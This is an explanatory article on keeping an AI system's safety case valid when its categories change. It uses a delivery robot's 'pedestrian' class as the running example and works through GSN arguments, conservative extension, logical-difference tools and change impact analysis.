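# Updating the concepts of a deployed AI system while keeping its safety case valid

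## What a system's ontology is, and what a safety case claims about it

An AI system that acts in the world has to sort what it encounters into categories. The camera software of a self-driving car distinguishes vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists; a chatbot's filter separates requests to answer from requests to refuse. In many industries where a failure can kill, the developer also writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The safety case also uses categories, many of them taken from the system. Engineers eventually revise the categories because the world has changed or the old ones were too coarse. After a revision, only some of the claims, tests and proofs still mean what they did before.

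An ontology is the set of categories, quantities and relations that a system, or the argument about it, uses to describe the world. This is broader than the usual sense in machine learning. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses "class ontology" to mean only the set of labels that a classifier chooses from. That sense is too narrow for a safety engineer, who also has to track quantities, such as the speed of an approaching person, and hazard lists that no classifier outputs.

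### A robot with one class too few

Suppose a company runs a delivery robot on city pavements. The robot's detector has a class "pedestrian", and the labelling guide told annotators to put any upright person on the pavement into it. E-scooter riders stand upright, so the class has included them from the start, although nobody decided that it should. The engineers now want to split the class into people on foot and e-scooter riders, because riders move faster.

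The robot's safety case rests on test results and a mathematical proof. The detector did not miss a pedestrian in 3,000 test encounters. The proof establishes that the robot stops before contact with a pedestrian, given certain assumptions about detection distance, braking and how fast a pedestrian can approach. The test log labels every encounter "pedestrian" and does not record how many of those people were riding. The engineer who wrote the proof chose the approach speed with people on foot in mind.

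### Where the categories are

Some of a system's ontology is in the system itself. The most visible part is the list of labels. Waymo, the self-driving car company, labels only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the camera images of a driving dataset. With a list like that, labellers need a rule, written or unwritten, for whether to put a person on an e-scooter in one of the three classes or leave them unlabelled, and which class to use. The ontology also includes state variables (the position, speed and heading of each object) and often a world model, which the software uses to predict what will happen next. If the delivery robot's planner predicts that everything labelled "pedestrian" will move at walking pace, the label includes an assumption about motion.

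The safety argument has its own terms. The robot's hazard list includes striking a pedestrian, and its operating limits confine it to certain pavements in certain weather. For a language model, the corresponding terms are often capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which the developer has to add safeguards or hold back. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the sample claim that a model cannot perform some harmful capability. The meaning of such a claim depends on how the capability is defined, and Lee and colleagues warn that such thresholds are often incomplete, overlapping or dependent on context.

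The evidence also depends on the ontology, because a test score needs correct answers to compare with, and people produce those answers by labelling. ASAM, an automotive standards body, describes how annotators create this "ground truth" by marking objects, areas and relations between objects in the raw sensor data, such as the relation between a pedestrian and a bicycle. An annotation scheme with relations can record a scooter rider as a person standing on a vehicle, which a flat list of classes cannot do. The scoring rule is also part of the ontology. If the detector reports a rider as a pedestrian, counting that as a success or an error is a decision about categories.

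These parts can stop matching each other. The engineers could split the class in the detector but leave the hazard list unchanged. Or the safety team could add a hazard for e-scooters while the detector still can't tell a rider from a walker. In both cases the test log keeps the old label until someone goes back and relabels the recordings.

### Retraining, drift and a change of ontology

Some notation helps distinguish a change of ontology from two more familiar events. Let $X$ be the set of inputs a classifier may receive, $Y$ the set of labels, and $f$ the trained classifier, which assigns a label in $Y$ to each input.

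Retraining under fixed categories replaces $f$ with a new classifier $f'$ and leaves $Y$ unchanged. The claim "the detector finds pedestrians" keeps its meaning, and engineers can rerun the old tests to check whether it is still true. Drift is a change in how often different inputs occur, such as when it snows more or scooters become popular. Under drift, $f$ and $Y$ stay the same, but the old test results describe a mix of situations that is no longer typical. A change of ontology replaces $Y$ or the rule for assigning labels to things. The old test set may then lack correct labels under the new ontology.

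Research on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing what it learned from old ones) makes similar distinctions. In *CLEO*, Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues (2024) distinguish a change in the data distribution from the arrival of entirely new classes, and add a setting that earlier work had mostly neglected, in which existing classes split into finer ones. Lin and colleagues isolate the effect of the labels by holding the data distribution fixed while $Y$ changes from one period to the next, though they note that in practice both can change at once.

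Both groups use the real example of Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street images for training driving software. Version 1.2, from 2017, had 66 classes. For version 2.0, in 2021, the curators relabelled the same images from scratch with a much longer list (124 classes by Muralidhara and colleagues' count; Lin and colleagues work with 116). The images did not change, so this was a change of ontology with no drift. The curators split the old class "sidewalk" into "sidewalk" and "driveway". A safety claim about detecting sidewalks, copied word for word from one version to the next, would therefore no longer cover driveways.

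In the robot's case, all of these events may happen together. Scooters become common, which is drift. The engineers then give scooters their own class, which changes the ontology, and retrain the system. Each event is still worth examining separately, because rerunning the old tests can address concerns about retraining but not about the categories.

### Claims, argument, evidence and context

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and developers in the automotive industry, healthcare and other fields have since adopted them. The best-known definition, from the UK defence standard Def Stan 00-56, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a shorter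 definition for AI models that also ties the argument to a particular context of training or deployment. Under both definitions, a safety case can claim only that a system is safe in a stated context, not that it is safe in general.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, an argument and context. A claim is a statement that the case has to support. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, each claim should be a single unambiguous sentence that is either true or false. Evidence is the results that support the claims, such as test reports, analyses, proofs and records from operation. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims and the smaller claims to the larger ones. Context is the definitions and assumptions that a claim depends on.

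Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation for safety cases, in the early 1990s. The current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). GSN has six basic elements. A goal (rectangle) is a claim. A strategy (parallelogram) describes the inference from a goal to its sub-goals. A solution (circle) refers to an item of evidence. A context element holds or points to contextual information. An assumption (oval marked A) is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A justification (oval marked J) gives a rationale. Solid-headed arrows mean "supported by", and hollow-headed arrows mean "in the context of".

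Part of the delivery robot's safety case might look like this:

- **Goal G1**: the robot is acceptably safe to operate on the pavements of its delivery area. Context C1, attached to G1, defines "pedestrian" by pointing to the labelling guide.
- **Strategy S1**, below G1: argue over each hazard in the hazard log. Context C2 identifies the log, and assumption A1 is that the log contains every credible hazard.
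- **Goal G2**, below S1: the risk of striking a pedestrian is acceptably low.
- **Goal G3**, below G2: the detector misses pedestrians no more often than the safety target allows. Solution Sn1 is the report on the 3,000 encounters.
- **Goal G4**, also below G2: the robot stops before contact with any pedestrian it detects. Solution Sn2 is the proof, and assumption A2 is that no pedestrian approaches faster than the speed used in it.

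A finished diagram shows only what its author asserts. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. The proof does not establish A2 either; whether real streets match the assumptions of a proof is the problem of the model gap.

C1 matters most when categories change, because context attached to a goal applies to everything beneath it. The definition of "pedestrian" at G1 therefore also governs G2, G3 and G4. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, found that the authoritative descriptions of GSN allow several readings of what context does. A hazard log offered as context might only define the term "identified hazards", or its inclusion might amount to a claim that the log is complete. Graydon imagines two reviewers who divide a large argument between them. One reads the log as a definition and sees nothing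 to check, while the other assumes that the first has checked it for completeness. As a result, neither examines a serious hazard.

His remedy is to use context elements only to define terms. The reader should understand the argument as if each defined term were replaced by its definition, and no term may have two definitions in force at the same place. Anything that could be true or false, such as the completeness of the log, needs its own element, as A1 has above. This is one researcher's proposal, he had few published examples to test it on, and the 2021 standard still describes context more loosely. But the substitution rule is very useful here. With the labelling guide's definition substituted, G4 reads "the robot stops before contact with any upright person on the pavement whom it detects, including one on an e-scooter". Comparing this version of G4 with A2 reveals the problem.

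### What it means to invalidate a claim

An engineer who says that a change has invalidated a claim may mean that the claim is false, that it is unsupported, or that it no longer has a definite meaning. This division is a synthesis rather than part of a standard, but its parts are familiar. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, claims should be true or false, and arguments should link them to evidence. Graydon shows how a claim's meaning depends on its definitions.

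G4 is false if a rider can arrive so fast that the robot is still moving when they meet. In that case, G4 was already false under the old categories, which included riders, and the plan to split the class only led someone to check.

Suppose next that the engineers add a goal for the new class, that the detector misses e-scooter riders no more often than the target allows. The 3,000 encounters do not support this goal, even if it is true, because the log does not show how many e-scooter riders the testers met, if any.

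The loss of meaning is easier to overlook because the text in G3's box and all the arrows stay the same. After the split, the detector may have no label "pedestrian" at all, or may keep the word only for people on foot. G3 could then cover walkers only, or walkers and riders, and until somebody chooses, no observation could show it to be true or false. If the test report uses the old definition and the detector's new specification uses the narrower one, "pedestrian" has two definitions in a single line of argument, which Graydon's rule forbids.

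These failures need different repairs. A false claim requires changing the robot or restricting where it runs, and an unsupported one requires finding more evidence or claiming less. A claim without a definite meaning needs a definition first, and may then turn out to be true, false or unsupported. The meaning therefore has to be clear before anyone decides on new tests. In a machine-readable version of GSN published by fortiss, a research institute in Munich, a challenge is called a "defeater" and may target any element, including a context or an assumption, not just a claim. The decision to split "pedestrian" is a challenge to C1.

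### Why AI strains the method

The classical safety case suits a fixed design, where engineers define the categories before they build the system. As Lee and colleagues describe it, engineers build an aircraft control system or a reactor to a precise specification, identify its hazards by systematic analysis, validate the system against fixed requirements, and then have a justification that largely holds until the next design change or certification cycle.

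With many AI systems, by contrast, developers train a large model on a general objective and only afterwards discover what it can do. Lee and colleagues give examples of behaviour found only in testing close to real use, including prompt injection, where text planted in a model's input diverts it from its instructions. If the hazard list has no entry for a newly discovered capability, somebody has to add one, because more testing under the existing entries will not fill the gap. Components also change often, sometimes without the owner's consent. A supplier may update a language model without telling a company that builds on it, so that the evidence in the company's safety case describes a system that no longer exists. Lee and colleagues grant that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilistic risk, human operators and drift in operation. They argue that AI systems differ in where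 and when the uncertainty arises.

General-purpose models add a further difficulty. In *What's Your Context* (2025), Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that engineers now put these models into clinical assistants and driving systems, and that their development can be more complex than established, context-specific assurance methods can handle. They nevertheless think that much of the trouble with safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) comes from using the method badly. Their 2026 paper objects that the literature on these models mostly treats a safety case as a justification written after development to support a decision to deploy. In older industries, engineers maintain the safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. The paper acknowledges that some AI work discusses the whole life of a system, but finds that it does so in too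 little depth.

They seem to be right about changing categories. Someone who expects to revise a safety case, rather than write it once to get a release approved, has a reason to record which claims depend on which definitions. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and Paterson (2025) list traceability and sensitivity to context among the long-established norms of safety assurance. They intend their approach to cover both narrow and general-purpose systems. For the delivery robot, traceability means being able to find every goal, hazard entry, test record and proof step that depends on the word "pedestrian".

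## Kinds of change to an ontology, and which of them preserve old conclusions

How much of that tracing a revision requires depends on how the engineers change the categories. Some revisions preserve every old conclusion, while others change whom the safety case protects without changing its text. Part of the problem is determining whether a revised ontology implies anything new in the old vocabulary. Logicians have an exact test for this, and software that runs it on medical ontologies with about 300,000 terms.

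### Six kinds of change

Ontology engineers have no common list of the changes they make. *A Change Language for Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs* (Hegde, Vendetti and colleagues, 2024) notes this problem in biology and medicine, where curators still create, merge and retire terms in the Gene Ontology more than twenty years after its first release. It proposes KGCL, a small command language for operations such as creating, renaming, retiring or moving a term and changing its text definition. *ATLAS* (Lu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ranks revisions by how disruptive they are in a system that uses language models to sort GitHub software projects into categories. Neither list was designed with safety cases in mind. The six kinds of change below are a synthesis that draws on both lists, not a standard.

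The mildest change is to add a category. Suppose a rival firm's delivery robots appear on the pavement, and the engineers add a class "other robot" for them. Claims about pedestrians keep their meaning, provided the new class takes nothing from the pedestrian class. Similarly, the revision that takes the least work in Lu and colleagues' system creates a category for the projects that fitted nowhere and reclassifies only those. Adding "other robot" does weaken one old statement, assumption A1, that the hazard log contains every credible hazard, because the engineers now know of something the log may omit.

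Splitting "pedestrian" into walkers and riders leaves the old claims meaningful as long as "pedestrian" still covers both groups. Whether a claim also holds for each group depends on its form. Goal G4 is about *any* pedestrian the robot detects, so if it is true, it is true of any rider the robot detects. But a rate for all pedestrians may not hold for each group. If one pedestrian in a hundred is a rider and the detector never misses a walker, then a detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand misses one rider in ten.

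Merging classes, by contrast, can remove a distinction that an old rule depends on. If a robot has to slow down near children and engineers merge the detector's child and adult classes, the robot can't follow the rule because the detector no longer distinguishes children from adults. The company has to drop the rule or slow the robot near everyone. Claims that held separately for children and for adults still hold for the merged class, including claims about rates, since the combined miss rate lies between the two old ones.

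The engineers can also keep the same list of categories and move a boundary. The labelling guide might begin to count people sitting on steps as pedestrians, or stop counting riders. If the category widens, somebody has to check every claim about all pedestrians against the people it now includes. If it narrows, those claims stay true but cover fewer people. If the engineers remove riders from "pedestrian" without adding them to another class, G4 is easier to satisfy, but the safety case no longer contains a claim that the robot stops for a rider.

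A concept is redefined under the same name when its boundary moves and nobody records the change in the safety argument. KGCL distinguishes this from renaming. One of its sample commands renames "hand" to "manus" but keeps the identifier, so the term still refers to the same body part. Changing a term's text definition, however, may change what the term refers to, even though its name stays the same. A rename is harmless and a safety team would probably notice it at once, but the team could easily miss a redefinition.

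Finally, the engineers might replace the whole scheme. The detector could sort moving objects by speed into slow, medium and fast, instead of sorting road users by kind. G3 and G4 then cannot be translated until somebody writes bridging statements such as "no pedestrian is a fast object", each of which is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence. Lu and colleagues' system replaces the scheme only after lighter repairs have repeatedly failed, because every item then has to be reclassified. But their ranking measures the work of reclassifying, which is a poor guide to danger because a redefinition may move very few items and still invalidate a claim.

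### Conservative extension

To find out exactly how a revision affects old conclusions, logicians treat an ontology as a theory, which is a list of statements, called axioms, that its author accepts as true. A theory *entails* a statement (written $\models$) if the statement is true in every possible situation where all the axioms are true.

Let $T_1$ be the old theory and $T_2$ the revised one, which keeps every axiom of $T_1$ and adds some. Let $\Sigma$ be the vocabulary that matters, usually all the terms of $T_1$. Then $T_2$ is a *conservative extension* of $T_1$ over $\Sigma$ if, for every statement $\alpha$ written only in terms from $\Sigma$,

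$$T_2 \models \alpha \quad\text{implies}\quad T_1 \models \alpha.$$

A conservative extension may add any number of consequences about new terms, but it adds none that are stated entirely in the old terms. A revision often deletes axioms as well, and then neither theory contains the other. *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2016) covers that case with a more general notion. Two theories are *inseparable* over a vocabulary $\Sigma$ if they entail the same statements in that vocabulary. Conservative extension is the special case in which one theory contains the other and $\Sigma$ is the vocabulary of the smaller one.

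Adding axioms to $T_1$ preserves old deductions whether or not the extension is conservative, because whatever followed from $T_1$ still follows from a theory that includes it. If the extension is conservative, questions in the old vocabulary that $T_1$ left open also stay open, and if $T_1$ is consistent, so is the extended theory.

Adding a definition of a new term is always conservative. The engineers could define "rider" as a pedestrian who stands on an e-scooter, and "walker" as a pedestrian who is not a rider. Botoeva and colleagues' proof starts with a situation in which the old theory is true and some statement in old terms is false. Applying the new term to whatever fits its definition doesn't change what the old terms apply to, so the old theory is still true and the statement is still false. The definition is now true too, so the enlarged theory is true in this situation and doesn't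 entail the statement. A split by definition is therefore conservative, even though it entails that every pedestrian is a walker or a rider.

### An extension that fails the test

Suppose that the engineers write no definitions and add these axioms instead, where $\sqsubseteq$ means "every … is a …" and $\sqcup$ means "or":

$$\text{Pedestrian} \sqsubseteq \text{Walker} \sqcup \text{Rider}$$
$$\text{Walker} \sqsubseteq \text{PavementUser}$$
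$$\text{Rider} \sqsubseteq \text{PavementUser}$$

The old theory already had the terms "pedestrian" and "pavement user", but it left open whether every pedestrian uses the pavement. Some people walk in the road. The new axioms settle the question. Any pedestrian is a walker or a rider, both are pavement users, and so

$$\text{Pedestrian} \sqsubseteq \text{PavementUser}.$$

This is a new consequence in old terms, so the extension is not conservative. Each added axiom contains a new term, so a reviewer who looked only for edits to statements about pedestrians and pavement users would find none. If the planner used the ontology to decide where to look for people, this error could make it ignore somebody walking in the road at a crossing.

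One way to find such consequences is to eliminate the new terms while keeping everything the axioms imply about the old ones. Logicians call this operation forgetting or uniform interpolation, and *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (Jung, Koopmann and Knorr, 2025) describes it. If the engineers eliminate "walker" and "rider" from the three axioms, only the statement that every pedestrian is a pavement user remains. An extension is conservative exactly when eliminating all its new terms gives a theory equivalent to the old one. Elimination isn't always possible, because in many logics the result can't always be written as a finite list of axioms.

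### An extension that passes and still breaks

Now let the old theory contain the axiom that pedestrians are slow, and let the engineers add that riders are pedestrians and that riders are not slow:

$$T_1 = \{\text{Pedestrian} \sqsubseteq \text{Slow}\}$$
$$T_2 = T_1 \cup \{\text{Rider} \sqsubseteq \text{Pedestrian},\ \text{Rider} \sqsubseteq \neg\text{Slow}\}$$

This extension is conservative, although it looks like a contradiction. In any situation where $T_1$ is true, we can let "rider" apply to nothing. Both new axioms are then true, because there is no rider to violate them, and the old terms apply to the same things as before. Every statement in old terms that was false in that situation is still false, so $T_2$ has no new consequences in the old vocabulary. If the engineers eliminate "rider", only the old axiom remains.

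Botoeva and colleagues also define a stronger test, *model conservative extension*. It requires that every situation in which the old theory is true can be turned into one in which the new theory is true by reinterpreting only the new terms. The extension passes this test too, by the same argument.

The robot then meets its first rider, $a$, and we add the observation $\text{Rider}(a)$. The theory now implies that she is slow, because she is a pedestrian, and that she is not slow, because she is a rider. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory like this entails every statement, so a planner that reasoned from it could derive both that the path ahead is clear and that it is blocked.

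The test checks only whether the added axioms change the consequences in the old vocabulary, so it can miss an old axiom that is false of the things the new term names. The false axiom here is that pedestrians are slow. The observation that shows it is false contains the word "rider", which is not in $\Sigma$.

A simpler check catches this case. A category is *satisfiable* if it can have a member in at least one situation where the theory is true, and "rider" in $T_2$ is not. This check is worth running on every new category alongside the test for conservativity. But it works here only because the theory includes an axiom that riders are not slow. If the engineers had added only the axiom that riders are pedestrians, the theory would have passed both checks and entailed that riders are slow. Assumption A2 of the robot's safety case contains the same mistake about approach speed, and somebody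 has to measure how fast riders move to find it.

Two versions that agree can also stop agreeing when a later revision adds something harmless to both. *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL* (Konev, Ludwig and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in abstract letters that fits the robot well. Both versions contain the axiom that every rider stands on an e-scooter. Version one defines a "fast mover" as anything that stands on a powered vehicle. Version two contains only half of that definition, that every fast mover stands on a powered vehicle. If $\Sigma$ contains "rider", "fast mover", "e-scooter" and "powered vehicle" but not "stands on", the two versions are inseparable. If an engineer later adds to both the fact that e-scooters are powered vehicles, version one entails that riders are fast movers, but version two doesn't. A team that had replaced version one with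 version two because the comparison found no difference would then be missing that conclusion.

### Logical difference on real ontologies

When two versions of an ontology are not inseparable, engineers need to know where the versions disagree. Jung and colleagues define the *logical difference* from $T_1$ to $T_2$ over $\Sigma$ as the set of $\Sigma$-statements that $T_1$ entails and $T_2$ does not. If $T_1$ is the old version and $T_2$ the new one, this set contains the lost consequences, and the difference from $T_2$ to $T_1$ contains the new ones.

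Many tools make a cruder comparison. ROBOT and Bubastis, the two that ontology users named in Hegde and colleagues' survey, compare only the two lists of axioms. They report the added and removed axioms, which is useful to an editor, but not the consequences. In the pavement example, they would list the three new axioms, and the reader would have to work out what follows from them.

Konev and colleagues wrote CEX2, a program that computes the logical difference between ontologies written in a mild extension of EL. EL is a description logic, one of a family of formal languages for ontologies. It can express "and" and "some" but has no "or", "not" or "only". CEX2 also requires that each category has at most one defining axiom and that no definition is circular.

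A non-empty logical difference contains infinitely many statements, so CEX2 cannot list them all. Under these restrictions, however, whenever two ontologies differ in what they entail about the relations between categories, at least one of the differing statements has a single category name on one side. CEX2 can therefore return a finite list of these names, called witnesses. A name is a left-hand witness if something new follows from being a member of that category, and a right-hand witness if there is a new sufficient condition for membership.

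The main trial used SNOMED CT, a medical terminology for health records. Konev and colleagues compared the January 2009 version, which had 310,013 category names, with the July 2009 version, which had 307,693. They looked for new consequences over 159 smaller vocabularies that the UK uses for particular purposes. For 118 of these, the July version entailed nothing new, so an application using one of them gained no conclusions from the release, however many axioms the editors had changed.

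In the other 41, the number of witnesses had little to do with vocabulary size. One vocabulary with 90,503 category names had 22 left-hand witnesses and 2 right-hand ones, while another with 75,879 names had 12,409 left-hand and 7,410 right-hand. Comparing the class hierarchies, which means looking only for changed statements of the form "every A is a B" between named categories, often missed most of the difference. In Labinvest, a vocabulary with 3,904 names, CEX2 found 2,520 left-hand witnesses, and the hierarchy comparison found 133 of them.

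One of the witnesses shows that editing one concept can change what the ontology entails about a distant one. The July version newly entailed that drawing blood from a vein for a blood test has an evaluation procedure as its focus. The axioms for "venipuncture for blood test" and "blood test" had not changed. The editors had added to the axiom for laboratory tests in general that they are evaluation procedures, and the new conclusion about the blood draw followed through the two unchanged axioms. A safety engineer who reviewed only the edited entries would not have opened the entry for the blood draw.

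The program was fast enough for practical use even on an old desktop computer with 3 GiB of memory. It took between about six minutes and half an hour for each of the 41 vocabularies when it compared the complete ontologies. When Konev and colleagues extracted the relevant part of each version first, all but four comparisons finished in under 40 seconds.

Konev and colleagues also compared 71 consecutive versions of the NCI Thesaurus, the US National Cancer Institute's ontology, from 2003 to 2010. To fit the language of CEX2, they had to delete some axioms, typically 5 to 8 per cent, so they missed any difference that depended on those. Most releases changed little, but between the January and March 2005 versions, 33,487 of the 38,020 shared category names were left-hand witnesses. They attribute such peaks mostly to changes in a few very general concepts. An earlier release had added a similar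 number of non-redundant axioms without causing a peak, so the length of a change log is evidently a bad measure of how much of an argument needs review.

### The cost in richer logics

CEX2 could not handle the robot's ontology, because splitting pedestrians into walkers or riders needs "or", and the axiom that riders are not slow needs "not". Both examples are small enough to check by hand, but in general the worst-case running time of such checks rises steeply as the language becomes more expressive. The results below come from Botoeva and colleagues and from Jung and colleagues. ExpTime means that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the ontologies, 2ExpTime means that it grows as the exponential of an exponential, and so on.

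| Language | What it can express | Cost of deciding conservative extension |
|---|---|---|
| EL without circular or repeated definitions | "and", "some" | polynomial time |
| EL with arbitrary axioms | the same, with no limits on definitions | ExpTime-complete |
| ALC | also "or", "not", "only" | 2ExpTime-complete |
| ALCO | also named individuals | 3ExpTime-hard |
| ALCFIO | also "at most one" and inverse relations | undecidable |

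The stronger, model-based test is undecidable even for EL with arbitrary axioms, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case.

The counterexamples, like the computation, can be impractically large. In ALC, the shortest statement showing that an extension is non-conservative can be triple exponential in the size of the theories, far too long to read. These are worst cases, and real ontologies may be much easier to handle. In CEX2's language, the shortest counterexamples can be exponentially long, but in one SNOMED CT vocabulary that Konev and colleagues examined, the longest example CEX2 produced had twelve occurrences of names. For richer languages, Jung and colleagues report that the only existing tools for the logical difference use uniform interpolation.

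Checking an update in a weaker language to save computation can miss new conclusions. Botoeva and colleagues give an example in which a theory is extended to say that every human eats some food, and that any food which is a plant is vegetarian. The extension is conservative for statements in EL. In ALC, which can express "only", it entails a new statement in the old vocabulary, that a human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian. A report that an update is conservative therefore has to name both the language and the vocabulary of the statements it covers. None of the languages in the table includes the arithmetic of speed and braking distance on which the robot's stopping proof depends, so the engineers need other methods for that proof.

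### Why a silent redefinition escapes

Suppose the annotators stop labelling riders as pedestrians, but the ontology file stays the same. Then $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the same list of axioms, so they entail the same statements in every vocabulary and every logic. The logical difference is empty, and a more powerful reasoner would return the same result.

This is because entailment is defined over every situation that makes the axioms true. In some of those situations "pedestrian" applies to everyone upright on the pavement, and in others only to people on foot. If the axioms are true either way, the theory doesn't determine which usage the annotators follow. That information is in the labelling guide, or in the annotators' habits. An ontology file can include the guide's wording as an annotation, but Konev and colleagues quote a description of annotations as comments that "do not carry logical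 meaning".

Engineers can make part of the guide checkable by the test if they write it as an axiom, such as "every upright person on the pavement is a pedestrian". Anyone who wanted to exclude riders would then have to change that axiom, and the comparison would show that an upright person on an e-scooter no longer counts as a pedestrian. This is worth doing for the terms a safety claim depends on most. It doesn't remove the problem, because "upright" and "pavement" now depend on the guide for their meaning, as "pedestrian" did before.

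KGCL helps in a different way, by recording each changed text definition as a separate entry in its change log. A safety team can treat every such entry as a possible change of meaning. This catches a change only if someone edited the text. If a labelling contractor teaches its new staff to skip people on scooters without changing any document, the team will see the change only by comparing the labels that old and new staff give to the same recordings.

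## Tracing a change through the safety argument

Once a safety team knows that a category has changed, it has to find the claims and evidence that depend on the category. Engineers call this work change impact analysis. Most researchers still start from a method more than twenty years old, which Kelly and McDermid describe in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. They based it partly on conversations with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who found it hard to recognise which changes mattered, to follow the indirect effects, and to justify how much of the safety case they had reworked. Their method is to treat the elements and links of a GSN diagram as a configuration and follow a change along the links.

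### Damage and recovery

The process has five steps. Engineers use the first three, the damage phase, to find out what the change may have broken, and the last two, the recovery phase, to repair it.

The first step is to recognise that something has challenged the safety case, and this can be difficult. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in the cabs of British trains. The safety argument assumes, perhaps without stating it, that drivers respond to the buzzer. If it sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption becomes false even though nobody has modified the train. A change of categories can also go unnoticed, because the people who edit a labelling guide often work in a data team and the safety team may never hear about the edit.

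In step two, the engineers express the challenge in GSN terms by putting a cross on an element of the diagram, always a requirement, an item of evidence or an item of context. If field data contradict a failure rate, for instance, they put the cross on the solution that contains the rate.

In step three, the engineers follow the links outward from the element marked with a cross. A challenge to a goal, strategy or solution also challenges its links to the elements above and below it and to its context. A challenge to a context element or an assumption spreads further, because everything beneath a goal inherits the goal's context. The engineers then have to consider the element that introduces the context and everything beneath that element.

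These rules find the *potential* impact. An engineer then identifies the *actual* impact by examining each flagged element and deciding whether the change really affects it. Kelly and McDermid describe their rules as pessimistic and leave this judgement to people, even when a tool does the flagging. They also suggest recording the reason for every "no impact" decision, since a wrong one can hide further effects of the change.

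In step four, the team chooses a repair. It can weaken a requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence, and it may have to change the design to get that evidence. The repair is itself a change, so the team must trace its consequences in the same way. In step five, the team rewrites the damaged part of the argument from the highest affected claim down to the evidence.

Kelly and McDermid's worked example concerns a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. One goal in the safety argument is the claim that the computer responds within 5 seconds. Two separate lines of evidence support it, a static analysis of the code (worst case 2.7 seconds) and a set of tests. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. Following the rules, they flag the analysis result, the claims that rest on it and the 5-second goal. The tests still support the goal, so the team could accept a weaker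 argument for a while. Kelly and McDermid think that rerunning the analysis on a corrected tool is probably the best repair. While checking for side effects, the team notices that the analysis depends on the instruction times being correct, an assumption that must also hold for the new run. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the team would need to rewrite the claim that gives the figure, but not the 5-second goal.

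### Splitting "pedestrian"

Suppose the delivery company gives its detector separate labels for walkers and riders, and keeps "pedestrian" in the safety argument as a name for both. This changes the labelling guide, so we put the cross on C1, the definition attached to the top goal. The trace from C1 reaches every goal, strategy and solution in the argument. It then flags the context of those elements, which adds the hazard log and the two assumptions, so all ten elements other than C1 are flagged.

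| Flagged element | Judgement on inspection |
|---|---|
| G1: the robot is acceptably safe | Wording unaffected, but it needs G2 |
| S1: argue over each hazard in the log | Cleared |
| C2: identifies the hazard log | Needs an update if the log gains an entry |
| A1: the log contains every credible hazard | Not cleared, because a rider could swerve around the robot and fall without touching it |
| G2: low risk of striking a pedestrian | Meaning unchanged, but it needs G3 and G4 |
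| G3: the detector rarely misses pedestrians | Meaningful once the team decides whether a rider labelled "walker" counts as detected |
| Sn1: 3,000 test encounters | Not cleared, because the detector has changed and the log doesn't identify riders |
| G4: the robot stops before contact | Not cleared, because it depends on A2 |
| Sn2: the stopping proof | Mathematics cleared, since the conclusion still follows from the assumptions |
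| A2: no pedestrian approaches faster than the speed in the proof | Not cleared, because riders are faster |

Only S1 and the mathematics of the proof need no further work. This is a small argument about one hazard, but a real one would have many more goals under S1, and some, such as a goal about battery fires, would have nothing to do with who counts as a pedestrian. Because the definition is at G1, the trace flags all of those goals too, and somebody has to clear them.

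The company could reduce that work by attaching the definition to G2 instead. The trace would then start in the branch about striking pedestrians and go further up only if G2 itself was in doubt. But a goal in another branch, such as one about pedestrians tripping over a parked robot, would then have no definition, or a second copy that somebody might forget to update. The top is probably the right place to define a word used throughout the argument, even though changing the definition then requires more inspection.

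### Repairing the stopping claim

The damage to A2 is the most serious, and a little arithmetic shows what a repair would involve. Let the robot travel at speed $v$, react after a time $\tau$ and then brake with deceleration $b$, while a person approaches head-on at speed $u$. To stop before contact, the robot has to detect the person at a distance of more than

$$D = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} + u\left(\tau + \frac{v}{b}\right).$$

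The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the person covers in the same time. With invented but plausible values of $v = 1.5$ m/s, $\tau = 0.5$ s and $b = 1.5$ m/s², the required detection distance is 4.5 m for a walker at 2 m/s and 9.75 m for a rider at 5.5 m/s (about 20 km/h).

If the detector reliably picks people out at 6 m, the argument has some safety margin, because the robot can then cope with approach speeds of up to 3 m/s. Kelly and McDermid recommend building in such margins, which they compare to a car's crumple zone. This margin is large enough if some pedestrians turn out to jog, but too small for riders.

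The company could weaken G4 to cover only people on foot. The proof would then support G4 again, but G4 would no longer cover riders. It could restrict the context to pavements that scooters cannot reach, if its delivery area has enough of them. It could fit a better sensor and collect evidence that the robot detects riders at 10 m. Or it could slow the robot to 0.7 m/s, where a detection distance of 5.8 m is enough.

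Slowing the robot can invalidate evidence elsewhere in the safety argument, even though it looks like the simplest of these repairs. A robot that took 8 seconds to cross a 12 m road now takes 17. If the hazard log has an entry for being hit by a car at a crossing, the evidence for that entry assumed the old speed. This branch would have been flagged in the first trace, and an engineer would rightly have cleared it, because changing who counts as a pedestrian doesn't affect the risk from cars. The slower speed does affect that risk, so the team has to go back to step two and put a cross on the crossing evidence.

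### What engineers do in practice

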